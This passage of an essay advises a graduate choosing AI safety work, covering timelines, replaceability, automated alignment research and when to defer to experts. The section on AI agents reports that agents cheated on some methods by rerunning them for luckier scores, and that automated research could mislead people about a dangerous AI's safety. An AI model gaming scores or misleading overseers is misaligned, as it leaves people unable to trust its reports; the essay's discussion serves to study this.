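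The graduate can do that with the same weights. Suppose she would contribute 1 unit on short timelines, 2 on medium and 3 on long if she took the engineering job, and 0, 4 and 5 if she chose training. The job is worth 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 3.0, and the training is worth 0 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4. Training is slightly better, but the two would tie if short timelines had four times the leverage of long ones instead of three.

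### Covering several timelines at once

A field with thousands of people can prepare properly for both a 2028 and a 2045 timeline, but one person can't. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for different scenarios instead of one strategy that handles them all. In Forethought's examples, detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable on short timelines, while outreach to school students, support for politicians in junior offices and building a strong AI safety field in China make more sense if there are ten years or more.

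The logarithmic model gives a rough way to divide work between the early and late scenarios. Suppose a field can do X years of work now, and another F years will follow only if AI comes late. If the chance that AI comes early is p, the field does best by putting p × (X + F) years of its present work into the early scenario, up to a maximum of X. With 1,000 years of work available now, 1,000 more to come and a 30% chance of early arrival, the field would put 600 years, or 60% of its present work, into the early scenario. The share is higher than 30% because the people who arrive later can work on the late scenario. The model assumes that the stakes are equal in both scenarios, and that work on one neither helps with the other nor brings in more people.

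Each member of the field can still specialise completely, because the field gets a 60/40 split if 600 people work on the early scenario and 400 on the late one. Delaney thinks people should specialise even when they agree about the forecast, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts planning for very short timelines and high-school students planning for longer ones. Which timeline each person should plan for depends on what they would have to give up.

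Ord supports hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify. But in his essay for Forethought, he worries that AI safety professionals have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. If he is right, the field has too few people founding research areas, writing books or climbing the ranks of government.

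One defence of emphasising short timelines is that most of the world acts as if transformative AI is far off. Ord himself says that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for its early arrival, so a small field that works almost entirely on short timelines might only be making up for everyone else. This is a fair defence, but the late scenario can be short of good work even if nearly everyone expects it, because a ministry that assumes AI is 20 years away isn't necessarily doing anything useful to prepare for it.

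Others disagree about what the field is doing. One critic of Ord's essay thought too much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time. Another argued that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, because such work is usually still useful if AI comes later, while long-term work is less likely to help if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, because researchers who prepare for 2027 could move on to other problems in 2028.

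Preparing for an early date can also do damage if the date passes. Ord expects some people who took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction to dismiss the whole field if 2027 is uneventful. He suggests that anyone who takes long timelines seriously should avoid statements that would look foolish in ten years and be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

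Nobody in the field seems to have counted how many people are preparing for each timeline, so the graduate can't look up which one has too few. But she can ask the lead researcher and the training programme what date each is planning for, and what they would do if it came three years sooner or ten years later.

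## Judging what you add: comparative advantage and replaceability

Even if the graduate knew which timeline had too few people preparing for it, she would still have to work out how much she would add by joining them. That depends on her own skills, on what her colleagues could do with the time she saves them, and on who would do the job if she turned it down.

### Who should do which task

Suppose the graduate joins a senior researcher in a team of two. To keep going, the team needs 6 units of operations work, such as hiring, accounts and finding an office, every month. In a month, the senior researcher can do 10 units of research or 8 of operations, and the graduate can do 2 units of research or 6 of operations.

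The team gets more research done if the graduate does the operations, even though the senior researcher is better at them. The senior can then do research all month and produce 10 units. If the senior did the operations instead, that work would take up three-quarters of their month, leaving time for 2.5 units of research. The graduate would add 2, for a total of 4.5.

The graduate has a comparative advantage in operations because she gives up a third of a unit of research for each unit of operations, while the senior would give up 1.25 units. The same reasoning applies to other support work, such as building the software that a lead researcher needs for an experiment.

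As training makes the graduate better at research, she gives up more research whenever she does operations. Once she can do more than 7.5 units of research a month, she gives up more research per unit of operations than the senior does, so the senior should take over operations. Suppose two years of training would make her as good at research as the senior, and that she produces nothing while training.

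| Team's research per month | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can do operations | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Team hires someone for operations | 12 | 10 | 20 |

If nobody else can do the operations, the team loses 180 units during her two years of training and then gains 2.5 a month, so it needs another six years to catch up, and the deadline may come before then. Under the early forecast, the next decade would give her an average of about 1.2 years in training and 2.0 years after it before the deadline. The team would lose 108 units on average and gain only 60, so she should stay in operations. Under the late forecast, it would lose 171 and gain 183, so training would be only slightly better than staying, even though it makes her five times as good at research.

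If the team can hire someone for operations, her training looks much better. The team loses 2 units a month while she trains and then gains 8 a month, which makes up the loss in six months. Even under the early forecast, the team loses about 29 units on average and gains 192. These figures leave out the new person's salary, but whether the graduate should train clearly depends a lot on how easily someone else could do her present job.

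### The replaceability argument

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine lives a week. Her taking the job would then save only one more life a week, rather than ten.

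MacAskill used this to argue that Sophie could do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving two-thirds of her income to the best charities. Someone else would take that job if she didn't, but they probably wouldn't give the money away. In his overall estimate, which he called conservative, half the good Sophie did at the charity would have happened without her. He didn't think charity workers generally add only a tenth of what they appear to, and he acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex in practice.

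80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. Its example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the organisation later apologised for oversimplifying the argument. It had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact is typically near zero, and it worried that this had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

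The apology gives several reasons why a hire may add more than the simple argument implies. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate might be much better than the next one, since organisations often say they find it very hard to hire. The person who would otherwise have taken the job is also free to do good work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you or, if you can't find out, focusing on whether the organisation does important work, whether you would be good at the job and whether it would build your career capital.

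In its revision, 80,000 Hours also withdrew a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The defence resembled MacAskill's argument that working as an engineer for a petrochemical company can be justifiable for someone who gives away much of the pay, because the company would otherwise hire another engineer. 80,000 Hours now points out that a very harmful job still does a lot of harm even if replaceability halves the effect. The same applies to someone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast but takes a job speeding one up because "somebody else would do it anyway".

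### How long the post would stay empty

Suppose an employer's top candidate would produce 10 units of work a month and the next-best candidate would produce 8. If the top candidate turned down the offer, the post would stay empty for six months while the employer searched again.

Over two years, the hire produces 240 units. The other candidate would have worked for 18 months and produced 144, so the hire adds 96. If the deadline comes after one year, the hire produces 120 units and the other candidate would have produced 48, so the hire adds 72.

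| Time until the deadline | Hire produces | Would have happened anyway | Hire adds | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| 1 year | 120 | 48 | 72 | 60% |
| 2 years | 240 | 144 | 96 | 40% |
| 5 years | 600 | 432 | 168 | 28% |

With a shorter horizon, the hire adds less in total, but a larger share of her work is work the employer would otherwise have gone without. If the deadline is at least six months away, she adds 48 units plus 2 for every month from her start until the deadline. The 48 units come from sparing the employer a gap, and the 2 a month come from being better than the other candidate. So if time is short, being available now can matter more than being the best candidate. If the graduate spends two years training before she takes a job like this, there is only a 40% chance under the early forecast that she will be in time to fill the gap.

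New employees also take time to become useful. If both candidates would need six months to learn the job, the hire produces 60 units in the first year, when the other candidate would have produced nothing. Over two years, the hire adds 84 of 180 units, or 47%. Including training time raises the hire's share because the employer would have had to search again before training the other candidate.

### Other applicants and where they go

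A crowded applicant pool can remove most of this advantage. If the employer could immediately hire someone else who produces 9.8 units a month, fewer than 5 of the 240 units the first hire produces over two years would be additional.

More applicants don't always mean a closer runner-up, though. If ability were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best of 100 applicants would be ahead of the second-best by only about 0.1 on average. But if higher levels of ability were exponentially rarer, the average gap between the top two would stay the same no matter how many people applied. Research ability could plausibly be closer to the second pattern. Employers also make mistakes when they rank people, so the graduate shouldn't assume that she is better than the runner-up just because she got the offer.

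The estimate goes back up if the displaced candidate does useful work elsewhere. Suppose the runner-up in the two-year example takes another safety job and adds 5 units a month there for the 18 months they would have spent in the first job. That is another 90 units, so the hire's decision adds 186 in total instead of 96.

The runner-up may displace somebody in turn. Todd (2012), in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect" and argued for following the whole chain of replacements. Suppose someone who produces 10 units a month displaces someone who produces 8, who displaces someone who produces 7, who displaces someone who produces 6 and leaves the field. If each person would produce the same amount in any of the jobs, output in the three jobs rises by 2, 1 and 1 units. The total gain is 4, the difference between the output of the person who joined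 the field and that of the person who left. If the last person instead finds a post that would have stayed empty, nobody leaves and the newcomer adds the full 10.

The graduate would add a lot if the field can create posts for everyone who is good enough, and much less if the number of posts is fixed. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) pointed out in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* that how much a newcomer adds varies between industries, partly with how strongly labour supply and demand respond to pay. In the simplest model of a labour market, each extra person who wants to work in a field raises the number employed by D/(D + S), where D is the percentage by which employers expand if pay falls by 1%, and S is the percentage by which the supply of workers grows if pay rises by 1%. If D is 1 and S is 2, three newcomers raise the number employed by one.

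AI safety doesn't work much like this model, because the number of posts often depends on grants and on how many juniors the senior people can supervise. Supervision also takes time from the seniors' own research. If the graduate does 2 units of research a month but takes up a fifth of the time of a senior who could otherwise do 10, she adds nothing overall until she improves. Similarly, a candidate who produces 10 units but reduces a supervisor's output by 3 is a worse hire than one who produces 8 and reduces it by half a unit. A very able graduate who needs a lot of help could therefore do more good by leaving a post to someone more independent, at least if the deadline is too close for her later work to make up for the time spent teaching her.

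### What safety organisations lack

In his May 2026 interview, Todd said that 80,000 Hours had asked organisations it considers impactful which staff they most lack. Many named operations staff, including managers and people who can do accounting, hiring and human resources. Todd described communications, including press work for organisations and independent writing, as another huge bottleneck. He also thought there was a huge need for people in policy and government, and said that more technical researchers would still be great.

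He didn't say how many organisations lacked each kind of staff, but he gave METR as an example of one short of capacity. METR has about 30 projects that could be very valuable, but only enough staff for one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to seven and a half years, and under the early forecast there is only a 25% chance of having even five years.

MATS's interviews with employers suggest a shortage of research leads more than of researchers in general. Employers can lack leads and still receive hundreds of applications for each post because most applicants need supervision.

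Safety is a small part of what AI companies do. In December 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at one of five large AI companies, under 1% at another, and in between at the other three. But the supply of junior researchers is growing quickly. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish research fellowships in 2026, as estimated, that will be five or six times the roughly 400 MATS alumni working in the field. A junior researcher is therefore probably easier to replace than a few years ago, unless the number of posts has grown just as fast.

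The shortage of operations staff makes the example of the two-person team more realistic. A research lead who can't find a good operations manager may have to do the work personally and get much less research done. Someone who has run an office for a few years could add more by taking that job than by retraining as a junior researcher. This may not apply to the graduate, since organisations that lack managers usually want people who have managed something before.

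### AI agents that do safety research

An employer with an empty post can also give some of the work to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten ways AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. They gave each problem to a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and saw the score before trying again. The agents shared results and worked for up to 48 hours.

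The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, including on tests they had never seen and on larger models. They closed 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one for reward hacking, which means gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users.

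For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the human researchers closed 20% of the deception gap.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. The agents could see how their ideas scored and improve them, but the researchers couldn't. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Some methods may have made the models worse at following instructions as a side effect. Scores for this fell after training on each of the ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them, but the tests were too small to tell whether these drops were real.

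The cost difference is harder to explain away. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Starting the agents from a researcher's idea also made no clear difference. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already picked the problems and decided how to measure success, so the result may be less discouraging for anyone training to direct research than it seems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues with a similar set-up, gave agents a single well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents also outperformed human researchers.

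AI is therefore most likely to replace an engineer who mostly adjusts training methods to raise a score on a fixed test. The graduate's engineering offer may include some of this work, because she would run experiments that somebody else has chosen. Suppose that after one year AI could do the job in the replaceability example as well as she could. She would then add 72 units whether the deadline came in two years or ten. The job could still be worth taking, but mainly for her first year's work and whatever she learned.

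Most jobs also include other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the group's first evidence on that question also pointed to "no". Engineers who can do the work that agents do badly may become more useful as agents get cheaper, because each engineer can then oversee more experiments.

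Somebody also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. Honest mistakes could be harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The risk is greatest when people can't easily tell good research from bad.

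### Judging which research is worth doing

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects AI to take over tasks with a score that anyone can check. Human researchers would still decide which scores matter, work out how AI could cause harm and interpret surprising results. This is a reason to invest in judgement instead of execution, as long as people really are better at judging.

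*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI-written research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, and the test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

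The models that scored near 50% included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. So a model can be very good at other work without being good at judging proposals. But with only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so it is hard to say whether one model is a better judge than another.

The human lead is also less impressive than it looks. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements made after a discussion, and rose further when they kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The models judged the proposals without any discussion. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and some had just six months of experience in AI safety.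 A newcomer who plans to become valuable through good judgement will probably need more than reading proposals alone.

Part of the models' problem may be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies it agreed with people on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were told to focus on other things. When the question was removed, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

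Tests in other fields also suggest that AI is weakest at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read research published up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers fairly well on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, that test rewards predicting what people will do, so a brilliant idea nobody else had would score badly.

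AI already seems to be better than experts at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight tasks typical of advanced AI research. A separate AI wrote the code, so the test measured how well the models planned experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best expert with less than half the computing power for experiments, and cost about a thirtieth as much to run. The lead is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

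Estimates of how long people will keep their remaining lead depend heavily on the measure of progress. The best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 on Sherburn's measure of efficiency, but every 14.6 months on their final scores. If these trends continued for the two years of the graduate's training, AI's ability would grow 256-fold on the first measure and about threefold on the second. Neither trend measures how well AI chooses problems, and skill at research with a clear score may not carry over to research without one.

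The graduate therefore has some reason to learn to choose and check research, not only to carry it out, but less reason to spend two years learning this before she starts work. If AI caught up with her judgement at the end of 2028, she would finish her training just as it stopped giving her an advantage. If she learned the same things in her first six months on the job, she could use them for a year and a half before AI caught up, although few people learn research judgement that fast.

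## Deciding whose judgement to follow, and how far

If the graduate takes the engineering job, the lead researcher will choose her experiments. She can accept that and still wonder whether they are the right ones. Until she learns to judge research herself, she will mostly have to rely on other people's opinions about this, as well as about when AI will arrive and which problems matter. But she can decide whom to trust, on which questions and for how long.

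### The case for deferring when time is short

People who have worked on AI safety for ten years know many objections that a newcomer would need months to find. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once compared working out whether AI threatens humanity's survival to doing a doctorate, which takes several years to give someone a well-founded view of one narrow area. He thought this question was harder than most thesis topics. Another safety researcher recalls forming an inside view by more or less shutting themselves in a room for months to think, while also reading and talking to other students.

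Under the break-even rule for training, if the median deadline is two years away, three months spent only on forming views must make the graduate's later work about 9% more valuable to be worthwhile. If those months have a one-in-ten chance of moving her to a project twice as valuable, the average gain is 10%, so she barely breaks even. If she would probably end up agreeing with the experts, she should start work.

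Coordinated work also needs people who carry out plans they haven't checked. A team can't finish an experiment in a month if each of its ten engineers first has to be convinced that it's the best one available. Nanda thinks people can be great engineers, research assistants or operations staff without an inside view, by finding someone smart they trust and doing what that person thinks best. He also wants researchers whose plans he considers hopeless to have enough staff to try them properly.

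He imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But a newcomer who divides the year between all ten research programmes will understand none of them, while one who picks a researcher at random and fully adopts that person's views might achieve something. The second newcomer has only a 10% chance of picking the right programme, but is much more likely to do good work on it if they do.

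### What a group loses when people copy

That example works because different newcomers will pick different researchers. If they all pick the same one, the field depends on one person being right.

Suppose people decide one after another whether AI will arrive early or late. Each has done private research that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. Each can see what earlier people concluded, but not what their research showed.

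The first person follows her own research. The next person does the same, even if his research contradicts her choice, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If these two agree, the third person should copy them even if his own research disagrees, since it is outweighed two to one. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied regardless, so she learns nothing from his answer and copies too, as does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade.

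The first two people are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

It stays at 20% no matter how many people follow. The table compares this with a group whose members each report their own research and then accept the majority's answer.

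| Number of people | Chance the latest person is wrong, if people copy | Chance the majority is wrong, if people judge independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 9 | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 20.0% | 4.2% |

Copying begins after 3.6 people on average, so a thousand people can agree when only about four people's research has affected the result.

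Copying the crowd is sensible for each person, because someone who ignored it would be wrong a third of the time instead of a fifth. To do better alone, she would need research that is right more than 80% of the time. But the group is worse off, because it never learns what the later people found. It could fix this without giving up deference if each person first reported what her own research showed, and then what she had decided to believe. Later people could then count the findings and still follow the majority.

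Real researchers are better off than the people in this model, because they can read one another's arguments and change their minds. But that takes time, so short timelines make a shared mistake harder to correct, while also making deference more tempting. If a field discovers after three years that it has been working on the wrong problem, it has seven years left to do something else if its deadline was ten years away when it started, but none if the deadline was three years away.

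### Having your own opinion about timelines

In March 2026, a writer described getting stuck while trying to decide what to believe about timelines. The writer thought forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the question, so there was little chance of improving on their views. The writer had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

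Rolling the die to choose between the forecasts would be a poor way to use them, because it ignores their disagreement. The graduate would plan as if her chance of finishing two years of training in time were either 40% or 93%, instead of the 67% she gets by giving both forecasts equal weight.

The writer came to think that nobody can simply "defer to the experts", because choosing between superforecasters with good records in general forecasting and heads of AI companies with inside information already takes some judgement about AI. People who adopt a date without knowing the reasons for it also can't tell when new evidence should change it. The writer eventually ranked careful deference above blind deference, and understanding the question itself above both.

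The graduate can get that understanding without building a forecast from scratch. She could spend an afternoon learning why Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project drew different conclusions from METR's report, and she would find that part of their disagreement is over whether growth in computing power for experiments explains the acceleration at Anthropic. If somebody settles that question, she will know which way to revise her view.

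She should also be careful when counting the people who agree. If nine forecasters are each right two-thirds of the time, their majority is wrong 14.5% of the time when they judge independently, but 33% of the time when they all rely on the same report. The earliest forecasts share much of their evidence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, complained that the agreement on short timelines was partly an illusion. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing extinction risk was based on the assumption that AGI was less than a decade away, and he thought many people believed this mainly because everyone around them did. He wanted them to say so, or to name the two or three people they relied on, so that he could argue with those people instead of a vague consensus. Evidence for early dates has grown since then, but a newcomer who repeats a friend's forecast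 still isn't providing new evidence.

### How much could newcomers have worked out for themselves?

Benson-Tilsen's main example of a shared mistake involves Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing persuaded many of the first people in AI safety to join the field. In 2016 Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. When people asked why, he explained how it might eventually help control what an AI values. He now wishes he had told them he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, because it seemed interesting, and because he knew mathematics.

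He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AGI, but thinks the people around Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. He blames this on many people deferring to the same person. He thinks deference is unavoidable because nobody can become an expert on most of the questions they care about, but that people could have avoided much of the damage by saying when they were deferring and staying open to approaches they couldn't evaluate.

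Wei Dai, another early writer on these questions, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that Dai had argued against them. He said Yudkowsky had aimed to build safe AI with a small team, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race. Yudkowsky had also, in Dai's view, written very confidently and done little to discourage people from relying on him. Dai thought that anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these strategic questions first.

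Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of them would take at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have done it when he started out. He protested that he had never recommended more deference, and said that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai accepted that he had partly misread the post, but still thought the example was a bad illustration of how to defer well, since many of the people involved could and should have deferred less.

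Dai seems right about the example, though his standard is too demanding for someone with a close deadline. A newcomer in 2016 could have learned that Yudkowsky had informed critics without mastering the strategy of AI development. Reading the best objections to a leader takes days, not the years needed to become the leader's equal. The newcomer would have learned from those objections which of Yudkowsky's claims were in dispute, though not who was right.

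Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic decisions but less good at making them. Benson-Tilsen thought skill at explaining was strong evidence of skill at deciding. But these are different skills, and a newcomer who has learned a lot from someone's explanations can easily come to trust their plans as a result.

The people with the most experience can also share a mistake. In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote that people who had been in effective altruism for longer generally had better opinions. Richard Ngo replied that on any question the whole movement gets wrong, people who have been in it longer have worse opinions, and nobody inside it notices. A newcomer who asks five people at the same conference doesn't get five independent opinions. It would be more useful to have one of those conversations with someone who knows AI well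 and thinks the field's plans are mistaken.

### Why research needs understanding

Nanda almost gave up on AI safety because people kept telling him to form an inside view. He thought he had to work out, before graduating, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help. He eventually did three internships in a row and then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability under Chris Olah. His views became clearer as he worked, although he still deferred on many points.

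He considered four reasons for forming an inside view. He doubted that it would make his beliefs more accurate, since he could easily find smarter people who had thought about each question for longer. He thought it would help the community notice mistakes, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. He cared much more about the quality of his research and about motivation, because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in.

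For most people who want to do research, research quality is the strongest of the four reasons. A researcher makes many small choices every day, such as which result to check, which odd finding to pursue and when to stop, and can't ask a mentor about all of them.

One researcher who replied to Nanda gave an example of how following an expert's advice can go wrong. Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. She has a detailed picture of how AI could cause harm and how several solutions might fit together, but she has to reduce it to a few words, so she tells him to make neural networks more robust. Bob starts a project at once and probably improves robustness in a way unrelated to what Alice had in mind.

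Suppose Bob has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on Alice's problem, because he doesn't understand why it matters, and a 50% chance on a different problem that he has thought through himself. He should choose his own problem unless Alice's is more than 50 times as valuable. He can do this while admitting that Alice is probably right about which problem is more important.

These numbers are invented, and a 1% chance seems harsh. The same researcher also thought that if Alice were willing to supervise Bob, he would probably do more good by carrying out her plans than by pursuing either of his solo projects. So the argument counts against taking a one-line recommendation from a famous scientist and working on it alone for a year. It is much weaker against the graduate's engineering job, if the lead researcher has time to answer questions.

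### Knowing what you have taken on trust

Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommended a way to defer without losing track of what you know. He had first accepted the case for AI safety research because of a short argument that a superintelligence would matter enormously and nobody knew what goal to give it. He later saw that this argument skipped several steps. For example, AI might become powerful so gradually that people could correct problems as they appeared, or it might be too early to do useful research. He still believed the conclusion, but he thought he should have noticed the gaps.

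Shlegeris compares this to writing a mathematical proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. If you haven't proved a step yet, you can type "sorry", and Lean will treat the step as proved while it checks the rest. You replace each "sorry" with a proof as you go. He wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in their beliefs. They can keep trusting an expert about a step, as long as they know they are doing so and what might change their mind.

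The graduate could write out her reasons for taking the engineering job in the same way.

| Step in her argument | What it rests on | What would change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| AI may automate AI research within a few years | Published forecasts | Evidence that the recent acceleration had another cause |
| The team's method would make that safer | The lead researcher's word | A serious objection that the researcher can't answer |
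| An AI company would adopt the method in time | Nothing yet | Learning that companies ignored the team's earlier work |
| She would do the job well | Her own past projects | Poor feedback in her first few months |

Writing this down might take an hour, and it shows her that she has no reason to believe one of the steps. Working researchers can have similar gaps. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help make powerful AI safe if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

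Shlegeris didn't want everyone to fill in every step. He worried about a culture where people are embarrassed to say they don't follow an argument, but also about one where they feel foolish for trusting anybody. He wanted someone in operations to be able to do the job without feeling insecure about knowing less than a full-time strategist.

### When the people you trust disagree

The graduate may trust two people who give her opposite advice. If she averages their answers to each question, she may end up with a plan that neither would support. Averaging the dates of two forecasts can cause the same problem.

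*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, argued that people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. In the debate that followed, a commenter proposed working out what each person's whole view of the world implies you should do, then finding a compromise between those plans, instead of combining people's probabilities. A funder can divide its money in proportion to how much it trusts each adviser. Someone with one career can let each adviser decide the questions that matter most under that adviser's view.

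Suppose the graduate gives 60 votes to the adviser who expects AI soon and 40 to the one who expects it later. The two advisers then have to settle which offer she accepts and whether she sets aside time to study.

| | Which offer to accept | Whether to set aside time to study |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who expects AI soon | 50 votes for the job | 10 votes against |
| Adviser who expects AI later | 15 votes for the training | 25 votes for |

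She takes the engineering job and spends one day a week learning to lead research. Both advisers get what they care about most, and she hasn't had to decide which of them is right about AI timelines.

Another commenter pointed out that the weights still matter a lot. If a funder's trust in someone falls from 50% to 30%, a fifth of its money moves elsewhere. The method is most useful when the plans can be combined. If one adviser thinks that working at an AI company makes catastrophe more likely and the other thinks it is the best way to prevent catastrophe, there may be no compromise.

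### A procedure for choosing whom to follow

The graduate can't investigate everything, so she should start with questions that could change what she does and that she can make progress on quickly. If two weeks of investigation have a 5% chance of moving her to a plan that is 50% better, the average gain is 2.5%. With a two-year median deadline, those two weeks take up about 1.3% of her expected future work, so the investigation is worthwhile.

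*Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that people spend too much time on the subject and that it frightens newcomers without helping them act. It suggests that anyone who changes strategy every time a company releases a model should look for work that makes sense on more timelines. The graduate's calculations partly support giving timelines less attention, since the results depended more on what the engineering job would teach her than on whose forecast she used.

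Next she should check the person she plans to follow. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) mentions spot checks as one possible way to choose whom to follow, but leaves the details as an open problem. A simple version is for her, not the lead researcher, to pick five factual claims at random from the researcher's papers or posts and trace each to its evidence.

She can learn a fair amount from even five checks. Suppose 5% of a careful researcher's claims are wrong, compared with 30% of a careless one's, and she starts with no idea which kind she is dealing with.

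| Errors found in five claims | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Chance the researcher is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 17% | 82% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% | 6% |

If she finds one error, she has reason to check five more claims, and if she finds two, she has reason to look for another supervisor. These percentages depend on her assumptions and on her ability to recognise errors.

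Someone can also get the facts right and still give bad advice. One example from the same debate about Yudkowsky is a forecaster who predicts AI progress very well but believes nobody can affect it. That forecaster could help the graduate estimate dates but not choose a career. She should therefore ask what the lead researcher recommended three years ago and what happened to the people who followed that advice. She will find few cases, and some will have turned out well by luck.

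Nanda suggests asking how quickly a person would find out if they were wrong. A mathematician whose proof fails learns about it fairly soon, but a moral philosopher may never get such clear feedback. AI safety contains both kinds of question. The lead researcher gets regular feedback on whether a training method changes a model's behaviour, but hardly any on whether that method will matter once AI is far more capable. The graduate therefore has good reason to defer more on the method's current effects than on its future importance.

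A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another, as the superforecasters' weaker forecasts of AI progress showed. Similarly, forecasting AI's abilities well doesn't show that someone understands governments or labour markets.

Once the graduate has chosen someone to defer to, she should decide in advance what would make her stop. Benson-Tilsen describes the people we defer to as stewards of our judgements, which we remain responsible for and can take back. He also suggests working out what would end our trust in someone on a topic, such as visible errors in their main argument or a history of plausible claims that later proved false. Checking for these signs can be easier than judging the topic itself. The graduate may not be able to tell whether an interpretability method will work on a future AI, but she can tell whether the lead researcher drops a claim after it fails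 a test.

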